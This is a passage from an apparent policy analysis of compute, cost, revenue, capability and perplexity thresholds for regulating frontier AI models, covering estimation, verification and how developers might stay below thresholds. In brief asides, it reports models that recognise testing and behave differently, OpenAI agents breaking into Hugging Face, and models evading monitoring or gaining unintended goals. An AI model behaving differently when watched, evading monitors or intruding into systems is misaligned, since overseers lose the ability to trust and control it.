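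The state laws have no such fraction. They count the compute used in the original run together with the compute used in a developer's modifications to an earlier model. This could be read to treat anyone who lightly fine-tunes a model above 10^26 operations as a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because such a company has hardly "trained" the model in the ordinary sense.

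### One training run, two estimates

A developer can estimate its compute from the model or from the hardware. The parameter-based method, which allows six operations per active parameter per token, gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. The hardware-based method uses the formula

C = N × H × L × U

where N is the number of chips, H is each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, L is the length of the run in seconds, and U is utilisation, the share of the maximum speed that the chips actually achieve.

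Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If the run lasted 75 days (6.48 million seconds) and utilisation averaged 40%, the total is 16,384 × 10^15 × (6.48 × 10^6) × 0.4, or about 4.2 × 10^25 operations, 12% more than the first estimate.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both results and average them. They recommend the geometric mean in one part of the study and the harmonic mean in another, but both means give 4.0 × 10^25 here.

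The hardware method needs less information about a model's design, which developers guard closely. But it counts all the chips' computation, including work the law may exclude, and its result depends heavily on utilisation. Large training runs typically achieve 20% to 60% utilisation, which in this example would give a total between 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

The guidelines let a provider choose either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the threshold. It must document its assumptions and their uncertainty, so the Commission could see how it reached the figure. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. Either allowance would make it very hard to classify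 V4-Pro, but is harmless for a model at four times the threshold.

### Checking a reported figure

A regulator can start by comparing the two estimates with each other and with the energy the data centre used. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. This would catch only gross errors. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a developer that reported half its true figure would stay well within the limit. A developer that falsified its figures carefully could also make them agree.

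Cloud companies have better evidence, since they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But these records show how much computing a customer bought more reliably than how the customer used it. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre. Around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' help. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the EU has the legal authority to demand such records, and suggest that developers could volunteer them as proof of compliance.

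These methods work only for runs that the regulator knows about. To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering, or governments could keep a register of large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report clusters with a maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second. That threshold was too high to cover every cluster capable of a large run. Meta's cluster for Llama had a maximum speed of only about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, yet at 40% utilisation it could have reached 10^26 operations in just under six months.

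A regulator can also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such performance is only a reason to investigate, because distillation or better training methods could explain it.

When a company lies, its employees may be the best source, since they can reveal runs that no outside record identifies. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool. The regulator still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

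The AI Office can now demand information from model providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

### When a developer should report

Developers learn gradually how much compute they will use. A year before training, they may know only how many chips will be available. They usually settle the model's design one to three months before training and test it with smaller runs in the last few weeks. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification when the developer commits its computing resources to the main run. Their study gives different timings for this point, ranging from a few days to four weeks before training starts.

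This fits the Commission's guidelines, but Erben and colleagues would add a second, more detailed report when training ends and a third when the model is final. These reports would help the regulator compare the forecast with the actual total and give a provider that disputes its model's capabilities an obvious time to submit test results.

The schedule depends on training having a clear beginning. Under the proposal, a company that updates one model continuously would notify the regulator when it commits to a programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

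### Counting cost and revenue

SB 1047 and New York's first version of the RAISE Act valued compute at average cloud prices. Using internal costs instead would favour companies that own their chips. Suppose a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $105 million to rent but costs its developer only $45 million in electricity and wear on its own machines. A $100 million threshold would cover this run if compute were valued at market prices, but not if it were valued at internal cost. Using market prices also stops a cloud company from keeping a laboratory below the threshold by giving it a discount.

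The FRONTIER Act instead counts what a company pays or owes. This amount is easier to check against invoices, but a discount from an independent investor could reduce it.

A cost test also has to specify whether expenses such as salaries and failed experiments count. Its effect changes with the price of computing. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and cite an estimate that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At those rates, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations at first and 3.5 × 10^26 three years later. Erben and colleagues conclude that cost thresholds are feasible but have little advantage over compute thresholds.

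Casper and colleagues want the law to set both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, and to apply when a developer exceeds either one. A developer could get below the compute threshold by replacing model-generated data with data written by people, which takes no compute, but that data is expensive and may push the developer over the cost threshold. Switching the other way saves money but can take enough compute to exceed the compute threshold.

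Revenue is easier to verify than cost, and the state laws add affiliates' revenue so that a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary. They do not add the revenue of an independent partner that sells the developer's model and keeps part of what customers pay. Such a partnership is sometimes an ordinary business arrangement, so a rule that always combined the two companies' revenue would cover too much. A narrower rule could combine it only when the companies developed the model together.

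Moving one contract from December to January can postpone a developer's new status by a year under the state laws, but only by about a month under the FRONTIER Act's monthly test.

### Which safeguard answers which kind of avoidance

| Safeguard | Where it exists | What it is good against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the parts together | EU guidelines, for merged models; US laws, for affiliates' revenue | Dividing a model or a company | Leaves out teacher models and independent partners |
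| Anti-splitting clause | Digital Markets Act | Dividing a service to avoid a threshold | The regulator may have to prove the purpose |
| Averages or rolling totals | Proposed for banks; FRONTIER Act | Temporary cuts and delayed sales | Irrelevant to training compute, which only accumulates |
| Penalties for false statements | AI Act | Under-reporting | Someone has to discover the falsehood |
| Whistleblower protection | EU and California | Under-reporting and hidden runs | California protects only certain safety staff |
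| Cloud companies' records | Mostly proposals | Under-reporting and hidden runs | Miss private and many foreign data centres |
| Designation | AI Act | Any method of staying below the threshold | The regulator has to notice the model first |

The AI Act has no equivalent of the Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting services. The guidelines partly make up for this by treating everything a provider develops from one pretraining run as the same model. A general anti-splitting clause would still be useful for new training methods outside the Commission's list, though a regulator would need emails or plans to show why a developer had organised its work as it did.

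Penalties for false statements do little in California because developers there do not have to report their compute. If every developer above a much lower level, such as 10^25 operations, had to file a compute figure, the state could check it. Casper and colleagues go further and propose itemised, auditable reports that give reasons for each estimate and exemption.

Designation is the only safeguard in the table that works against a developer that stays below a compute threshold without a false report or an artificial split. California, New York and Illinois have no designation power.

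Some safeguards can themselves be gamed. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the size of the largest known training run, so that it would rise automatically. But a leading laboratory could then influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run. They prefer continuous review by an expert regulator, but warn that developers might time their disclosures to influence that too.

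### Whether any developer has avoided a threshold

Neither Erben and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues identify an AI developer that has deliberately avoided a legal threshold. The closest example in either paper is DeepSeek's cost figure for V3, which shows how much a narrow count can leave out. But DeepSeek published the figure in a technical report, not a regulatory filing, and no law with a training-cost threshold was in force at the time, so the figure does not show that DeepSeek was trying to escape regulation.

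V4-Pro is more suggestive of avoidance because its pretraining compute is estimated to be only 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company trying to avoid the AI Act might stop there, but so might one that had run out of data, chips or time. The estimate alone does not show why DeepSeek stopped when it did, or even whether the model's total training compute is below the threshold.

The lack of a confirmed case of avoidance is weak evidence that it is rare, because enforcement of the AI Act has only just begun and regulators have no reports as detailed as those that revealed banks' year-end cuts.

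## How accurately each test selects risky models

A threshold can select the wrong models even if every developer complies with it. Nobody has a list of dangerous models to check a test against, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a proxy with measured capability, which is also only a proxy for risk.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the best-known case for compute thresholds, at a time when pretraining took up nearly all of a typical model's training compute. It argued that compute was the best available first filter. Compute is easy to estimate early and can be verified. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer using a given method cannot reduce it without weakening the model.

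They also called compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute tracks loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, but each link is loose. They therefore wanted a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine most of the safeguards a developer needs.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and pointed to small new models that beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released a year earlier and took about five times as much compute to train.

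Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for further testing. Their reply answers the concern about over-inclusion, because a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to undergo tests that clear it. It is a weaker answer to under-inclusion, since a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes those tests.

Data from the research group Epoch AI give a rough idea of how loosely a model's abilities track its training compute. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute.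 Among models of the same generation, compute can distinguish a small model from a giant one, but it is little help in comparing the abilities of two models on either side of a threshold. Epoch left out reasoning models, for which the relationship may be different.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it thought were below but could not rule out. Only two, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

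Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that about two new models a month exceeded 10^25 FLOP during 2024. If that rate had continued, there would be nearly 70 such models by December 2026. The actual number is probably higher, because developers now have far more computing power.

The list of 33 includes some models that seem poorly suited to rules about catastrophic risk. Three of them, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. Others, such as Inflection-2 from 2023, are now far less capable than the leading models. Meanwhile, Epoch thinks OpenAI's small but capable reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

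Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast the number of models above 10^26. Epoch first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and sampled from that distribution.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
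|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: an investment boom with many leading developers | About 80 | 528 |

These figures include only "notable" models, such as those that advance the state of the art or have many users, and all versions built on one pretraining run count as a single model. A law that counted versions separately would cover more models.

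Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* similarly forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. A regulator could register 300 models but could hardly examine each one closely. The state laws are easier to manage in this respect because their main duties fall on developers, and one developer may have many models.

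### Why a fixed number ages in two directions

As computing power grows, more models cross a fixed threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, and that one million could handle dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A leading company can now cross the EU threshold with a training run small enough to be an experiment.

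Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year. After one year, a developer needs 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the US states' threshold. After three years, it needs only 7.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too.

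Moving the threshold cannot correct both errors. Raising it exempts the mediocre models but also more of the efficient ones, while lowering it covers the efficient models along with hundreds of harmless ones. Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising the threshold include evidence that the covered models are fairly safe and the arrival of small firms that would struggle with the duties.

People sometimes measure algorithmic progress by the falling price of AI, which exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model to answer the benchmark's questions, which can fall while training compute rises.

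For example, a developer could replace a model that has 200 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens with one that has 50 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training compute rises from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is further above the EU threshold. However, the new model takes only about a quarter as much compute per token to run. If the two models score equally well, the cost of running a model with that score has fallen by about three-quarters. Cheaper chips and better software for serving customers also reduce the cost of use without making training more efficient.

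### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning do to the proxy

After pretraining, developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count the compute used in such later training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. That advice is now outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a comparison of four OpenAI models in December 2026. The capability scores below are Anthropic's, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the compute estimates are from Epoch AI.

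| Model | Estimated training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Baseline | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Lower (better) | 137 |
| o1 | Above 10^25, no exact figure | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Above 10^25, no exact figure | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because OpenAI pretrained a larger model. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Existing laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count all operations equally, and each operation may add much more ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

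Letting a model reason for longer can also greatly improve its performance without changing its training compute. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that an early version of o3 solved 76% of a set of visual puzzles, and 88% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle.

The largest training runs have not reliably produced the best models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than any other model whose compute it could estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. On the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 and o3 both score 147 and GPT-5 scores 150.

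Pretraining still matters, although *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* reported growing evidence in early 2025 that returns from it were stalling. The paper warned that if they did, many more companies might produce leading models, and regulators could no longer watch just a few. OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen steeply, beginning with GPT-5.3. Compute may therefore be a better guide to new models than it was in 2025, though some of the improvement presumably comes from better algorithms.

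### Money

Epoch AI's list allows a rough historical test of revenue as a proxy. Suppose a law in 2024 had combined the EU's 10^25 threshold with California's revenue test. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, both of which Epoch AI puts above 10^25, but its 2023 revenue was only about $100 million, so it would have been in the lower tier. The Saudi oil company Aramco also trained a model slightly above 10^25, Metabrain AI, and its oil sales would have put it in the upper tier. The law would have required more of Aramco than of Anthropic, one of the three leading AI companies.

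The laws' revenue tests are better at covering today's leading developers than the companies just behind them. Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities and places it about six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Z.ai reported 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, roughly $43 million, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Its revenue would have had to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 for it to count as a large developer in 2026, even if GLM-5.3 had crossed the compute threshold.

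For other companies, revenue is hard to establish. DeepSeek is private and does not publish accounts. Its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose income would count as an affiliate's revenue under the state laws. A state attorney general would need the accounts of both businesses, which are in China.

A training-cost threshold would have missed some of the best models of their time. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, well below the $100 million threshold in SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, so the leading models have probably passed $100 million since, but a model that matches them a year later may cost less than that.

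Total spending is a better measure of which companies are trying to build frontier models, but the right threshold changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending might not have covered Anthropic in 2023. Today a company could exceed it while spending a small fraction of what the leaders spend.

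### Capability

A capability test would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 above Grok 4, but ranking by compute does not. However, benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions published in 2020. The best model scored 43.9% that year, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Models cannot legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

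GPQA Diamond, a harder test of graduate-level science, has nearly reached the same point. The leading models all score between 91% and 95%, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, while human experts score about 65%. The test has 198 questions, so the highest and lowest of the leading models' scores differ by eight questions. At a score of 93%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is nearly two percentage points. A regulator therefore could not use such a test to decide which models match "the most advanced" under the EU AI Act.

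An old benchmark can still show whether a model has passed a fixed level. If experts decided that 80% on some virology test marked a dangerous level of knowledge, the test would still be useful even if the best models scored 99%. But experts would have to set that level using evidence about actual attacks, which is much harder to get than test scores.

Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model. The Epoch index includes the reasoning setting in entries such as "GPT-5.1 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.5 (32k thinking)", because the same model gets different results with more or less time to reason. Access to tools, the wording of the instructions and later fine-tuning also affect scores. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements of this kind can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A law with a capability threshold therefore has to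 specify the setup. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Test results also come too late to serve as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. A thief could steal a model before the developer has a finished version to test.

Even a good measure of capability doesn't fully measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well potential victims defend themselves. Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase after the launch of Claude Fable 5 in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls are reassuring about everyday fraud and hacking, but they could easily miss a rare attack on a power grid.

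### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure falls between compute and capability.

At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the actual next token was assigned probability p, the loss at that point is −ln p. The average of these losses is the model's loss on the whole text, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

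*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards before each step up. These proposals are for voluntary pacing, but a law could use the same measurements to decide which models it covers.

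One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. If a developer gets the same loss with a third of the compute, its model stays on the same side of a perplexity threshold. A staff member at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. A developer can also measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before most capability tests would make sense.

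*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, supports publishing perplexity figures but warns that they are hard to compare between companies. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model also scores better on text that resembles its training data. Researchers can correct for the differences in tokens, and a regulator could test every model on the same secret collection of recent texts.

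The bigger objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised the same objection. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also argued that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

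In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much improvement perplexity misses. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict Epoch index scores from log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit. Ivanov cautions that this share may not be the same for closed models. The share could also be higher under a real limit, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit did not restrict.

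Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan argued that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still excel at chemistry. To stay under a compute threshold, by contrast, a developer would have to train its model less.

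*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity does not always mean better answers, even without manipulation. Suppose one model always gives the correct word a probability of 60%. It picks the right word every time, and its average loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Another model gives the correct word a probability of 95% in nine cases out of ten but only 4% in the tenth, where it confidently picks a wrong word. Its average loss is lower, at 0.37, and so is its perplexity, because it gives the correct word a higher probability than the first model does in the other nine cases.

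Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would work better as a safety programme than as a legal test, because regulators would have to decide how to combine the four measures, and hardly anyone yet knows how to standardise two of them.

### Three ways to keep a threshold current

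The simplest method is a scheduled review, like California's yearly recommendations or the FRONTIER Act's review every two years. (The European Commission can amend its threshold at any time.) Reviewers can consider any evidence and change the measure as well as the number, if the law allows it. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so the largest run would grow about 25-fold between reviews held two years apart.

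A law could instead link the threshold to an index, as SB 1047 would have linked its dollar figure to inflation. One possible index is "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a base year. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26, and a model that had fallen below the states' threshold would be covered again. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy than raw compute but much harder to measure. Developers keep their best methods secret, and an industry average would overstate the efficiency of a firm that uses old methods.

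A law could also use a capability index such as Epoch's, to which researchers can add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy. Anthropic gives o3 a score of 149 and Epoch gives it 147, so with a threshold of 148, the choice of index would determine whether the law covers o3. The scale can also change. Epoch AI has described frontier progress as 0.6 units a year on one version of its index, whereas the trend that Ivanov cites is 16.6 points a year. If a statute named only a score, the index's owner would change which models the law covers by rescaling the index.

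A relative threshold covers models that are close enough to the largest or best ones of the day. This keeps the number of covered models fairly stable. In Epoch's median forecast, 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, while the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches 235. Kumar and Manning expect a similar definition to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028.

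A relative threshold can cover a stable number of models and still select the wrong ones. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 when xAI released it in February 2025. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's unusually large run would then have exempted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a competitor's model that came out the same month and was one of the best available.

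A relative test based on capability would avoid that problem but, like the EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, it could leave out a dangerous new model only because the leading models had improved. Legislators could reduce this risk by adding a fixed capability level above which the law covers a model, however far ahead the leading models are. A regulator would still have to set that level and replace the benchmark when it became too easy for new models.
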